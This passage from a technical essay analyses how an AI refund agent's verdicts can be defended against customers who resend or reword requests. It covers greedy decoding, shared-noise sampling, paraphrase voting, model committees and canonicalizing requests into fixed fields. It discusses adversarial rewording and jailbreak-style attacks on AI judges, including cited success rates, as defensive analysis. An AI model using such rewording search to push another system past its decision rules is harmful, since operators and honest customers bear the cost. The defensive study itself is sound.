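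These mismatches don't show that verdicts would change. Even a difference in the last bit of one logit counts as a mismatch, and most such differences are far too small to reorder the top tokens. Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug for the intended use. Still, an operator who needs a guarantee should test the exact model and configuration in use. Qin and colleagues' own serving system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and machine-checked proofs cover its scheduling and kernels. It generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes.

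All of these guarantees hold only while the model, software and hardware stay the same. After an update, a customer who was refused earlier might get a different answer by submitting the same text again. A company that rents its model through another firm's interface also depends on that firm to offer a deterministic mode.

### One random draw for every wording

Greedy decoding makes decisions repeatable, but it also changes them. An agent that approved the close-call refund in 40% of runs would refuse it every time. Greedy decoding also has a reputation for lowering the quality of longer answers, as De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025) note in *Waste Not, Want Not*. They propose Gumbel consistency sampling, which keeps the model's probabilities but uses the same random numbers for related requests.

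The method relies on a known way of sampling a token. For each token i, the computer draws a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and converts it into Gumbel noise, g_i = −ln(−ln u_i). It then picks the token with the highest value of

ln p_i + g_i

where p_i is the model's probability for that token. Token i wins with probability exactly p_i, so a single answer looks the same as one from ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling uses new noise for every answer. If the operator reuses the noise, an identical text gets an identical answer (provided that the logits also stay the same), and a similar text tends to get similar tokens.

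De Mijolla and colleagues prove how often two texts then lead to the same token. If the texts give token k the probabilities p_k and q_k, both select it with probability

p_k q_k / [p_k q_k + Σ_{i≠k} max(p_i q_k, q_i p_k)]

Now suppose that the verdict is a single "approve" or "deny" token and that two wordings have approval chances p and q, with p the smaller. The sum has only one term, the larger of (1 − p)q and (1 − q)p. Since p is smaller than q, that is (1 − p)q, and the denominator becomes pq + q − pq = q. Both wordings therefore win approval with probability pq/q = p. In the same way, both fail with probability 1 − q. The remaining probability is

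1 − p − (1 − q) = q − p

so two wordings disagree with probability |p − q|. No other method that keeps both approval chances can do better, because two approval rates that differ by q − p require at least that much disagreement.

The same noise also limits what an attacker can gain from many wordings. A wording wins approval when ln p + g_approve is greater than ln(1 − p) + g_deny, or equivalently when

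g_deny − g_approve < ln[p / (1 − p)]

The left side is the same for every wording. The difference between two independent Gumbel numbers follows the logistic distribution, so applying the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to both sides turns the condition into u < p, where u is a single random number uniform between 0 and 1. The shared draw therefore sets one threshold for the case, and a wording succeeds only if its approval chance is above that threshold. If the wording with the highest approval chance fails, all the others fail too, so the attacker's overall chance of success can't exceed that wording's approval chance, however many wordings they try.

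Rounding can change the verdict under greedy decoding when p is very close to 50%, and under a shared draw when p is very close to u. A shared draw therefore spreads the risk across values of p but doesn't remove it. If rounding moves p by half a percentage point, there is a 0.5% chance that u falls between the old and new values and the verdict changes.

### How much consistency the shared draw adds

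De Mijolla and colleagues tested the method on 300 questions from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models. GPT-4o mini reworded each question, and four small open models answered both versions at a temperature of 1. A separate model then scored how similar the two answers were in meaning.

| Model | Independent draws | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 86.3 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 85.6 | 87.4 |
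| Mistral 7B | 72.0 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3 base | 71.2 | 80.1 |

The gain was only about two points for the two chat models, the kind a company would use for customer service. Averaging token probabilities over several paraphrases raised all four scores further. Ordinary sampling at roughly half the temperature helped as much as shared noise, and greedy decoding gave the most similar answers.

The result for greedy decoding may not carry over to close calls. At most steps of an ordinary answer, one token is the clear favorite, and greedy decoding picks it for both wordings. In a close yes-or-no decision, greedy decoding gives different verdicts whenever the probability of a yes is above 50% for one wording and below 50% for the other. Two random wordings of the close refund get different verdicts 37.5% of the time under greedy decoding (2 × 0.25 × 0.75) and 48% of the time under independent draws.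 Under a shared draw, they disagree at most 17% of the time for any set of wordings whose probabilities average 40% and stay between 25% and 60%. So the shared draw is the most consistent of the three for a single-token verdict on this case. The experiment measured the similarity of whole answers, so it doesn't test this prediction.

### Where the cap fails

The cap assumes that the verdict is one token and that the wordings affect only its probability. An agent that reasons first makes hundreds of random choices before the verdict. The basic version of the method assigns noise to positions in the answer, so one extra word at the start changes the noise paired with every later word. De Mijolla and colleagues therefore developed the version in the table above, which carries most of the noise over from one position to the next. This version increased the overlap between answers, but they warn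 that it doesn't guarantee consistency.

Carrying the noise over can't solve the underlying problem, because once two answers differ in one token, the model computes different probabilities for everything that follows, and the verdict no longer depends on comparing p with u. In the worst case, each wording behaves like a new independent draw, and the shared noise gives no protection against rewording. An operator could restore the cap by running each text many times to estimate its approval chance, then comparing that estimate with a stored u. Each decision would then take many times more computation, and errors in the estimates would still give persistent customers a small advantage.

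A third possible verdict also lets the attacker exceed the cap. Suppose one wording splits evenly between "approve" and "deny", and another splits evenly between "approve" and "refer to a manager", so each has a 50% approval chance. The first succeeds if the noise for "approve" is higher than the noise for "deny", and the second succeeds if the noise for "approve" is higher than the noise for "refer". At least one succeeds unless "approve" has the lowest noise of the three, so the attacker's chance is two thirds. To avoid this, the operator can add up the probabilities of all the other verdicts and compare the approval chance with u.

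### Who controls the draw

Servers usually generate random numbers from a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. SGLang lets users set a seed for each request, which is useful for research but would defeat this defense, because a customer could try one seed after another, as with ordinary resampling. Getting the clear refund approved this way would take longer, but the seed that worked would have a threshold below 2%. If the noise depended only on the seed and the token's position, that seed would lead to approval in every single-token decision with an approval chance above 2%, including all close calls. The customer could reuse it for other refunds or share it.

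The operator should therefore generate the seed from a secret key and something the customer can't change, such as the order number. If the seed came from the message text, account or chat session, a customer could get a new draw by rewording the message or opening a new account or session. Using a single seed for all orders would also be a mistake, because an unlucky threshold of 10% would lead the company to approve every close refund request.

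Storing the first verdict would also stop a customer from gaining by resending the same text, but a fixed draw lets the system respond to new facts without giving the customer another random chance. Suppose an employer's letter raises the approval chance of the close refund from 40% to 80%. A customer who sends the letter after a refusal has a threshold between 40% and 100%. The second request succeeds if that threshold is below 80%, which has a chance of two thirds. The overall chance of approval is 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 80%, the same as for a customer who included the letter from the start. With a new draw, it would be 88%.

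### The refund under both defenses

In the refund example, we assume that greedy decoding approves a text exactly when its approval chance is above 50%, and that the shared draw works as it does for a single token.

| | New draw each time | Greedy decoding | Shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close case, resending | 2.5 attempts on average | never succeeds | 40%, however many attempts |
| Close case, random rewording | 2.5 attempts on average | 4 attempts on average | at most 60% |
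| Clear case, resending | 50 attempts on average | never succeeds | 2%, however many attempts |
| Clear case, random rewording | at least 10 attempts on average | never succeeds | at most 10% |

Greedy decoding does little to protect the close case. It approves the one rewording in four that has an approval chance above 50%, so a customer needs to try four random wordings on average to get an approval, and 11 for a 95% chance of one. Without greedy decoding, those numbers are 2.5 and six. In the clear case, no rewording has an approval chance above 10%, so greedy decoding blocks them all.

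The shared draw, by contrast, stops at least 40% of attackers in the close case, no matter how long they persist, but lets up to 10% succeed in the clear case. The operator can adjust this balance by changing the temperature. Halving it squares the odds, which raises the maximum share of attackers who succeed from 60% to 69% in the close case and lowers it from 10% to 1.2% in the clear case. Most of an operator's refusals are likely to be clear ones, so a shared draw at low temperature may be better than greedy decoding or a shared draw at full temperature.

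The assumption about greedy decoding is a simplification, because an agent that reasons before deciding can reach the less common verdict by following the most probable token at each step. Suppose that, under sampling, the agent starts with the customer's hardship in 60% of runs and approves 60% of those. In the other 40%, it starts with the deadline and approves 10%. The overall approval rate is 0.36 + 0.04 = 40%. Greedy decoding, however, always starts with the hardship and always approves. Resending the same request would still be useless, but the share of wordings that succeed could be higher or lower than one in four, and some wordings of the clear case might also succeed. The operator would have to run many paraphrases to measure this.

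### A wording that always works

One objection to determinism is that a successful wording can be reused reliably. Under greedy decoding, a customer who finds one can publish it, and everyone with a similar close case can then get a refund on the first attempt. With new draws, even the best wording succeeds on the first attempt only 60% of the time. A denial is also more informative under greedy decoding, because it shows the customer that the exact text will never work and that they can move on to another.

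The objection is largely correct for close cases. Greedy decoding raises the average number of attempts needed to get a refund from 2.5 to four, and a single forum post can lower it to one. But random sampling is not much safer, since a customer who can resend the best wording needs only 1.7 attempts on average. A wording with a strong effect can also be reused when some randomness remains, as nearly all the contexts in the *JevOut* study could be. A published wording for close cases doesn't help a customer with the clear case, where greedy decoding provides most of its protection.

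A shared draw limits the damage. A customer who copies the best wording starts with a 60% chance instead of 40%, but a refusal is then final unless the facts change. Because every order has its own threshold, a success on one order is little help in predicting the next.

Determinism also helps the operator look for such wordings. With greedy decoding, one run shows whether a paraphrase is approved. With random sampling, it takes dozens of runs to tell a wording that is approved 60% of the time from one that is approved 40% of the time. The operator can also replay a suspicious approval exactly and test whether a change to the agent's instructions fixes it. However, the change may raise the approval probability of other wordings above 50%, so the operator has to run all the paraphrases again.

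## Majority votes over paraphrases

A successful wording works because the agent decides on that exact text. An operator can dilute its effect by having the agent decide on several versions of the request:

1. A language model rewrites the customer's message K times, keeping every fact. K is an odd number, such as five, so that the vote can't tie.
2. The agent decides on each version in a separate run.
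3. The system returns the verdict that won more than half of the runs.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose that each vote goes to approval with the same chance p, independently of the others. A particular pattern of i approvals and K − i denials then has probability p^i (1 − p)^(K−i), and there are C(K, i) such patterns. Adding up all the outcomes in which approvals win gives the chance that the customer gets the refund:

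P(K) = Σ_{i=(K+1)/2}^{K} C(K, i) p^i (1 − p)^(K−i)

With five votes on the close refund, the chances of exactly three, four and five approvals are 23.0%, 7.7% and 1.0%, so the chance that a majority approves is 31.7%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of votes.

| Votes | Close case, approved per attempt | Close case, mean attempts | Clear case, approved per attempt | Clear case, mean attempts |
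|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 2% | 50 |
| 3 | 35.2% | 2.8 | 0.12% | about 840 |
| 5 | 31.7% | 3.2 | 0.008% | about 12,900 |
| 9 | 26.7% | 3.8 | 0.00004% | about 2.7 million |
| 67 | 4.8% | about 21 | practically 0 | practically never |

Five votes therefore protect the clear case very well but barely help with the close one. In the close case, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of success needs eight attempts instead of six, while the operator pays for five decisions on every request, including requests from honest customers.

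The poor result for close calls follows from how slowly random variation averages out. The number of approvals has mean Kp and standard deviation √(Kp(1 − p)). A majority requires K/2 approvals, which is Km above the mean, where m is the margin. Measured in standard deviations, that distance is

m√K / √(p(1 − p))

To keep approvals below 5%, the distance has to be about 1.645, the point on a bell curve with 5% of the area above it. Solving for K gives

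K ≈ 2.7 p(1 − p) / m²

Near p = 0.5 the numerator hardly changes, so the number of votes needed grows as one over the squared margin. For the close refund, with a margin of 0.1, the approximation gives 65 votes and the exact formula gives 67. A margin of 0.05 requires about 270 votes, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 6,800.

A vote also helps the attacker when p is above one half. If all five votes were runs on the 60% wording, the approval chance would rise to 68%. The vote can help the operator only if the rewriting lowers p below one half.

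Two adjustments reduce the number of decisions that voting requires. The system can stop as soon as one verdict has three of the five votes. This gives the same result with an average of 3.1 decisions in the clear case and 4.1 in the close one, but the runs must happen one after another. The agent can also use greedy decoding on each version. Only one rewording in four has an approval chance above 50%, so each vote then goes to approval 25% of the time instead of 40%, and the margin grows from 0.1 to 0.25. With five such votes, 10% of attempts are approved, and nine votes bring this below 5%. This calculation assumes that the rewritten versions are a random sample of all possible wordings, whatever the customer wrote.

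### Why paraphrases tend to vote together

In practice, the rewritten versions all come from the customer's message and may keep its emphasis, its tone and the order of its facts. The same model then judges them all. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, show what this does to a vote, using models that control robots. They write the model's response to version k of an instruction as

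A_k = a* + b_k + ε_k

where a* is a correct action, b_k is the systematic bias that this wording causes and ε_k is random noise with mean zero. If the system averages K responses, the expected squared error is

‖(1/K) Σ b_k‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖ε_k‖²

The second term shrinks as K grows, because independent noise cancels out. The first term is the square of the average bias, and it shrinks only if the wordings bias the answer in different directions. If all K responses come from the same text, every b_k is equal and the first term stays the same as K grows.

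The experiments used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns a camera image and an instruction into arm movements. It had learned each simulated task, such as putting a particular black bowl on a plate, from one fixed instruction. The system chose the movement closest to all the others instead of taking a majority vote, because movements aren't yes-or-no verdicts.

| Instructions behind each movement | Success | Change from trained wording |
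|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | 85.6% | |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% | −38.0 points |
| Vote over three paraphrases | 53.2% | −32.4 |
| Vote over four random samples from one paraphrase | 58.0% | −27.6 |
| Vote over three paraphrases and the trained wording | 68.8% | −16.8 |
| Vote over four random samples from the trained wording | 86.4% | +0.8 |

The vote over paraphrases alone recovered only 5.6 of the 38.0 points lost, a gain statistically indistinguishable from chance. Adding the trained wording to the vote helped, but this was still far worse than using that wording alone. Choosing the paraphrase on which the model was most confident also left success 28.0 points down.

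Voting was also slow. On a related model, four queries took 2.98 times as long as one, even when the computer processed them together and analyzed the image only once. Eight took 5.78 times as long.

A language model had accepted all the paraphrases as equivalent to the original, but one of the authors judged that 78 of the 240 used in the tests, or 32%, changed the task. This hardly affected the main result, since the loss from one paraphrase was still 35.7 points among those the author judged equivalent. In a refund request, though, changing "I was dismissed" to "I left my job" changes the merits of the case. If 32% of refund paraphrases had such faults, all five in a set would be faithful only 15% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva's story variants passed a similar check, although that check covered only the core conflict and not every relevant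 detail.

### From robots to verdicts in text

The split into bias and noise holds for any system, but the 38-point loss probably doesn't carry over. OpenVLA was trained on one good wording per task, whereas a refund agent has learned from a huge variety of text and has no single favored wording for a paraphrase to replace. Li, Tan and colleagues point out that combining prompts can work for language models because different wordings are comparably good. Stronger robot models were also less sensitive to paraphrasing. On tasks that could be identified only from the instruction, a paraphrase lowered the scores of two newer models by 10.4 and 7.2 points, compared with 36.8 for OpenVLA.

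Direct evidence from text is more favorable. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) had GPT-4o mini label texts using differently worded prompts. Average agreement rose from 0.71 with single prompts to nearly 0.9 with majority votes over five prompts and 0.95 with ten, though according to the study, voting doesn't necessarily make the labels more correct. Such an average can also rise mainly because of the clear cases. In the refund example, two panels of five independent votes disagree on the close case 43% of the time, only slightly less than the 48% for two single runs.

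When votes are correlated, adding more of them has diminishing value. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, uses the standard formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two votes. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent votes. However large N becomes, N_eff can't exceed 1/ρ. Equivalently, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves, the variance of the average vote never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. *Model Capability Dominates* concludes that telling each voter to use a different problem-solving strategy doesn't lower ρ.

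Suppose rewriting the refund request changes nothing that matters, so every vote has the same approval chance as the customer's own wording. For wordings chosen at random, the spread in the example allows a correlation between votes of at most about 0.1. At that level, the 67 votes meant to bring approvals below 5% are only as effective as about nine independent votes, which approve roughly 27% of attempts. An unlimited number of votes would approve exactly the wordings whose approval chance is above 50%, which is no better than greedy decoding without a vote.

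How well the defense works therefore depends on how much of the customer's wording survives the rewriting. The best wording has a 60% chance of approval, compared with an average of 40%. If rewriting removes more than half of that 20-point advantage, the average chance of approval per vote falls below 50%, and extra votes make denial more likely. If it removes less than half, extra votes make approval more likely. An operator can measure this loss by running the rewriter on messages with known approval chances.

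### Training on paraphrases

Li, Tan and colleagues made the robot model OpenVLA less sensitive to paraphrasing by continuing its training on the same demonstrations, with 210 paraphrases in place of the original instructions. Paraphrasing an instruction then caused no measurable drop in success (the change was +2.0 points, compared with −38.0 before). A control model given the same amount of extra training on the original instructions still lost 32.0 points, so the variety of wordings made the difference. The improvement extended to polite and wordy phrasings withheld from training. Voting over paraphrases no longer did any harm, but it had no measurable benefit either. The training took about an hour and added no overhead to later decisions.

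A model can also become insensitive to wording by ignoring the instruction altogether. To test for this, the researchers gave the robot the instruction for a different task in the same scene. It completed the original task in 2.8% of trials, compared with 2.4% before the training, so its behavior still depended on the instruction. They couldn't tell whether it had become less sensitive to smaller changes in meaning.

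If similar training worked on a refund agent, it would narrow the range of approval chances across wordings but wouldn't widen the margin, so resending the request would work as well as before. The training would be much more useful with greedy decoding, which refuses every wording of the close case once they all have an approval chance below 50%. The operator would need permission to train the model, and would have to check that an employer's letter still changes the verdict.

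### Committees of different models

Voting over altered copies of a prompt became a popular defense against jailbreaks in 2023. SmoothLLM, one such defense, changed random characters in several copies of a prompt and followed the majority of the model's answers. Many jailbreaks then contained computer-generated gibberish that stopped working after a few such changes. Jailbreaks in ordinary sentences survive typos better, and in 2024 other defenses tried paraphrases and summaries instead. Attackers then added paraphrasing to their own searches for effective prompts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes an attack that combines small token changes with paraphrasing. It succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against an AI judge based on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. A majority vote among seven different models reduced this to 19.3%.

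Maloyan also proves a condition under which such a committee is safe. The committee must have an odd number of models, each of which always gives the same verdict on the same text. If more than half of the models each return verdict c on the original request and on every rewording in a permitted set, the committee also returns c on all those rewordings, because those models form a majority whatever the others do.

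The theorem requires most of the models to be individually immune to rewording, which is usually not true on a close call. In the close refund case, the agent approves some wordings and denies others even under greedy decoding. If the other models behave similarly, none is immune and the theorem provides no guarantee.

The committee may still do better than its members, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose there are three possible wordings and each of three models approves a different one. No model is immune, yet every wording loses by two votes to one. Or suppose each model approves a random quarter of wordings, independently of the others. A committee of three then approves 16% of wordings, and a committee of seven approves 7%. The attacker needs an average of four attempts against a single model, 6.4 against the committee of three, and 14 against the committee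 of seven. If every model approves the same quarter, the attacker still needs only four against either committee.

Real models fall between these extremes. Maloyan found that attacks developed on one open model worked on another up to 62.6% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

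The Condorcet jury theorem, the usual argument for committees, doesn't help much with close calls. The theorem is that the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the committee grows, provided that the members err independently and each is right more than half the time. A close call may have no right answer. Even if one verdict is right, a committee whose members find it only slightly more than half the time must be very large to be reliable, because the required size grows as the inverse square of their margin above one half.

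### Averaging probabilities

Counting votes discards information, because a version with a 51% approval chance can count as much as one with 99%. De Mijolla and colleagues combine the probabilities themselves. Their system runs the model on n rewordings in parallel and, at each step, gives token j the probability

Q_j = (1/Z) Π_i (P_ij)^(1/n)

where P_ij is the token's probability under rewording i, and Z scales the results so that they add up to 1. The system then draws one token from this combined distribution. The formula is a geometric mean, which stays low if any of the rewordings makes the token very unlikely. An ordinary average sometimes selected tokens that only a few of the rewordings favored, and the answers were worse.

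For a single "approve" or "deny" token, the formula averages the log odds. Suppose three versions have approval chances of 52%, 53% and 25%. Under greedy decoding, a majority vote would approve the refund by two to one. The combined approval chance is 43%, so greedy decoding from the combined distribution would deny it. The third version outweighs the other two because its approval chance is much further from 50%.

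Averaging reduces the effect of wording but leaves the random draw in place. Three versions with approval chances of 25%, 40% and 60% combine to 41%, and if the system samples from that, the attacker still needs about 2.5 attempts. Majority votes push the approval chance away from 50%, whereas averaging only makes it vary less with wording. The experiments are consistent with this: with ordinary sampling, averaging raised the similarity of answers to reworded questions by only 0.2 to 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. When the answers also shared their random noise, averaging added 1.8 to 2.3 points.

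An operator should therefore combine averaging with greedy decoding or a shared draw. Averaging takes as much computation as voting, because the model must still process every version. It also requires token probabilities, which Maloyan notes are unavailable for proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

### Using a split vote as a warning

An operator can also use a vote to detect close calls, even though it won't settle them. Five independent votes split 91% of the time on the close refund and 10% of the time on the clear one. The system can then treat requests that split the vote differently, for example by requiring a larger majority, applying a fixed default or asking a person.

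Some evidence suggests that disagreement between runs is more useful for deciding when not to answer than for reaching a better answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested agents that answer questions in several steps. A majority vote over three runs raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.1%. When the system answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose to 88.1%, but it answered just 55% of the questions. Llama 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved by 6 points or more, while Gemini 3 Pro gained about one point.

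Other results are less encouraging. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) gave two small models 198 very hard science problems. Voting made the models less accurate on most of the problems, and using the level of agreement to decide when to vote didn't help, because the models often agreed on wrong answers. In the robot study, disagreement between paraphrases was only a weak early sign of failure. A failing attempt showed more disagreement than a successful one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

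These tests measured whether agreement predicts correctness, but a refund system has an easier task. It needs to detect the variation between runs that an attacker exploits by resending a request, and a split vote measures that variation directly. A model that is consistently wrong may need fixing, but retrying won't change its verdict. The more serious weakness is bias shared by all the paraphrases. If a customer's framing survives the rewriting and raises every version's chance of approval to 90%, all five votes will be for approval 59% of the time, and the system will give no warning.

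The simplest response is to require a larger majority. The last column of this table shows how much that harms a customer with a strong case, whose request the agent approves in 90% of single runs.

| Approvals needed out of five | Close case, mean attempts | Strong case, approved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 99% |
| 4 | 11 | 92% |
| 5 | 98 | 59% |

Requiring all five votes for approval means denying every split request by default. This treats persistent and patient customers almost alike, but it refuses two in five customers with strong cases on their first attempt, and many of them will reasonably try again.

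For small refunds, an operator may prefer to approve close calls by default, since someone who already has the money has no reason to retry. But approving every split request would be a mistake, because one stray approval out of five would be enough, and an attacker with the clear case would need 10 attempts instead of 50. Requiring at least two approvals raises that number to about 260, and the close refund succeeds 66% of the time on the first attempt.

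Referring split requests to a person preserves the most flexibility, because a person can ask for documents or notice a circumstance the agent missed. The staff time required depends on how many requests are referred. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 refund requests are as close as the first example and the other 950 are as clear as the second. Referring every split vote sends 137 requests to staff, and 91 of them are clear cases with one or two stray votes. At ten minutes each, the 137 requests take 23 hours. If the system refers only votes of three to two, staff see about 32 requests and spend a little over five hours.

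Referring only three-to-two votes to staff leaves more room for attackers than referring every split vote. Suppose the staff decision is final and a customer with the close case resends the request after each automatic denial. The customer's chance of getting automatic approval before a person sees the case is 13% if only three-to-two votes are referred, compared with 1% if every split vote is.

A harder caseload would produce many more referrals. In the question-answering tests, the three models that benefited from the filter left 38 to 46% of questions unanswered. Based on GPT-5's figures, a single run would have been right on about 69% of the questions the model left unanswered, so reviewers would spend much of their time confirming correct answers. Customers can also add to the workload by repeatedly resending a clear case, which will split the vote about once in every ten attempts. Each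 split takes up a staff member's time, even if the answer is always no.

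## Canonicalizing the request before deciding

A vote over paraphrases mixes the customer's wording with others. An operator can instead try to remove the wording before the agent decides. A canonicalizer is a function, c, that turns differently worded inputs into one standard form. If x and y are two wordings of the same request, an ideal canonicalizer gives

c(x) = c(y)

and the agent sees only c(x). It must also give different forms to requests that differ in a relevant fact. Otherwise a function that turned every message into a blank page would qualify.

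With an ideal canonicalizer, rewording a request is no better than resending it. But resending still works if the agent makes a new random draw each time, so an attacker would need 2.5 attempts on average to get the close refund approved. The operator also has to make the agent give the same verdict every time it sees the same standard form, for example with greedy decoding.

### Three ways to standardize a refund request

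The weakest canonicalizer is a short program that only removes extra spaces and replaces unusual symbols with ordinary ones. It takes almost no compute and can make a model more reliable even when nobody is attacking it. Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026), in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, worked with text full of irregular spacing and odd characters, many of them from checkboxes. Their models repeated themselves and produced malformed output until the team normalized the text. Under greedy decoding, cleaning also stops a customer from getting a new verdict by adding a space. But it doesn't undo changes of wording, so a customer with the close refund still needs only four random rewordings on average.

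A stronger method has a language model rewrite each message in a plain house style. Researchers tried rewriting as a defense against jailbreaks in 2023, and in 2024 they tried back-translation, in which a model guesses the request from a draft answer. Rewriting evens out tone and vocabulary, but two versions of a request rarely come out identical, and the customer's emphasis may remain. The rewriter can also change the facts. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite 285 scenarios, and only 262 passed a check by two other models. Copying this procedure would add three model calls before every decision.

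The strongest method extracts facts from the message into fixed fields and discards the message. For the refund, the fields might be the number of days past the deadline, the reason for the delay, whether the customer sent proof, and how many late refunds the customer has had before. The agent, or an ordinary program, then decides from this record alone. The table shows how each method would probably handle some changes to the refund request.

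| Change to the message | Cleaning | Model rewrite | Fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces or odd characters | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Synonyms, politeness, insistence | Survives | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Hardship moved to the first sentence | Survives | May survive | Removed |
| "They let me go" becomes "we agreed that I would leave" | Survives | Survives | Survives if it changes the reason field |
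| First mention of lost health insurance | Survives | Survives | Lost unless a field exists for it |

Fixed fields remove the most rhetoric, but they can also remove relevant facts the form's designer didn't expect, such as the lost health insurance.

### A refund policy turned into logic

Auto-formalization takes extraction further. A language model translates ordinary text into logical formulas, and a solver, a program that tests whether formulas can all be true at once, works out what follows from them. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe a commercial service of this kind from Amazon Web Services, where most of them work. The service, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. A refund agent could apply the same steps to a customer's claim:

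1. Before any questions arrive, a language model splits the policy into passages and translates them into variables and rules. Staff can inspect, test and correct the result.
2. For each question and answer, three language models separately write down a premise P (the stated facts) and a conclusion C (the claim), using only the policy's variables.
3. The solver compares the three translations. By default, ARc goes on only if all three support the same claim, and otherwise reports that the text is ambiguous.
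4. The solver combines P with the policy, M. The answer is valid if M and P together imply C, and invalid if they imply the opposite. If they imply neither, ARc reports that the answer could be true or false.

An and colleagues tried this on an airline's refund policy. In one case, the airline denied a passenger boarding on a flight that operated. ARc translated this into a premise with three parts (the flight operated, the passenger did not travel, and the reason was denied boarding) and the conclusion that the passenger was eligible for a refund. A request that said "they turned me away at the gate" should translate to the same premise.

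The solver found that the premise contradicted the policy. An early sentence of the policy rules out refunds for anyone who missed a flight that operated, and a later passage lists exceptions. The automatic translation had turned both into unconditional rules. ARc displayed the two conflicting rules, so the staff could see what to correct. Other gaps required a decision about the policy itself, such as whether only passengers who did not fly can get a refund for a five-hour delay.

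The close refund would have the same problem. If the policy tells staff to weigh hardship against the deadline but doesn't say how, neither approval nor denial follows from it, and the solver would leave the case undecided. Every wording that produced the same premise would get that result, so retrying would be useless, but somebody would still have to choose a default or review the case.

ARc rarely approves a wrong answer but fails to recognize most of the right ones. An and colleagues ran 563 question-answer pairs three times each, using uncorrected policy translations. ARc wrongly approved 10 of 558 invalid answers (1.8%) and recognized 169 of 1,131 valid ones (14.9%). They emphasize a "soundness" of 99.4%, the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would score 100%, which they partly acknowledge by also reporting the recognition rate. Claude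 Sonnet 4.5, judging the same answers directly with extended thinking, recognized 55.0% of the valid answers and wrongly approved 8.8% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 42.4% for ARc.

Several hours of human corrections raised the number of valid answers ARc recognized on the airline policy from 11 to 20 out of 44, and reduced its wrong approvals from two to none out of 18 invalid answers. Eighteen answers are too few to rule out a wrong-approval rate of 15%, and only about a third of the tests were new to the people who made the corrections. If a refund agent did equally well, more than half of the customers entitled to a refund would have to wait for a person. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is acceptable for a refund but slow for a chat.

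The loss of accuracy may shrink as models improve. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a solver on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. They sampled several formal translations of each puzzle, discarded those that led to no answer or to more than one, and took a majority vote among the rest. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 39.9% of the puzzles with one translation and 78.0% with 20, but the token count rose from about 6,300 to 125,000 per puzzle. Kimi K2.5, a newer model, solved 95.7% by reasoning in ordinary language and 95.4% with ten translations and a solver, so formalization barely reduced its accuracy. However, the filter relies on each puzzle having exactly one right answer. It could discard a correct translation of a close refund case because the policy allows both verdicts.

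### The close call can move into a field

In the system that Hamotskyi and colleagues built for the German central bank, an ordinary Python program makes the final decision. The bank lends against securities, and staff must check each security's prospectus, which can run to hundreds of pages. A language model extracts and interprets facts such as the currency and principal amount, with a supporting quotation for each. The program then applies six criteria and accepts the security only if it meets all of them.

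With two different models, the system reached the right decision on 82% and 84% of prospectuses, compared with 60% for an earlier system that marked relevant passages. Of the securities it accepted, 9 to 10% were ineligible, and it rejected 18 to 20% of eligible securities. Hamotskyi and colleagues did not test a model that reads the prospectus and decides directly, so their results don't show how much the fixed fields reduce accuracy.

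In one of their examples, the model still makes a judgment even though a program makes the final decision. The principal amount must be fixed, and the prospectus gave it as "up to" a certain sum. The model accepted this as fixed because it read the phrase as only limiting how much the issuer can sell. That may be correct, but it is an interpretation, and the Python program receives only the result. In the refund case, the extractor would have to decide whether "we agreed that I would leave" counts as losing a job. *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (2025), which similarly combines extraction with a solver, acknowledges that its guarantee covers only the application of the rules and not the extraction.

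An operator can avoid much of this interpretation by collecting the fields directly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an eligibility system in which a language model drafts rules from legislation in advance, citing the legal source of each, and a solver applies them to the applicant's data. If customers enter that data in a form, they have no prose to reword. They can still try each option in a menu, but every choice is a specific claim that the company can check.

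### Searching for a different record

Any extractor that can produce more than one record has a boundary where a small change in wording changes the record. Suppose a message changes in small steps from "they dismissed me" through "they asked me to leave" and "we agreed that I would leave" to "I resigned". If the first and last versions produce different records, at least one step must change the record. A customer who left a job under pressure may be able to use the wording on either side of that boundary without lying.

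The attacker's task is then to find wordings that produce a new record. Let r be the share of rewordings that do so, and q the chance that a new record leads to approval. If each record keeps its verdict, a rewording succeeds with probability rq, and the average number of further rewordings after a first refusal is

1 / (rq)

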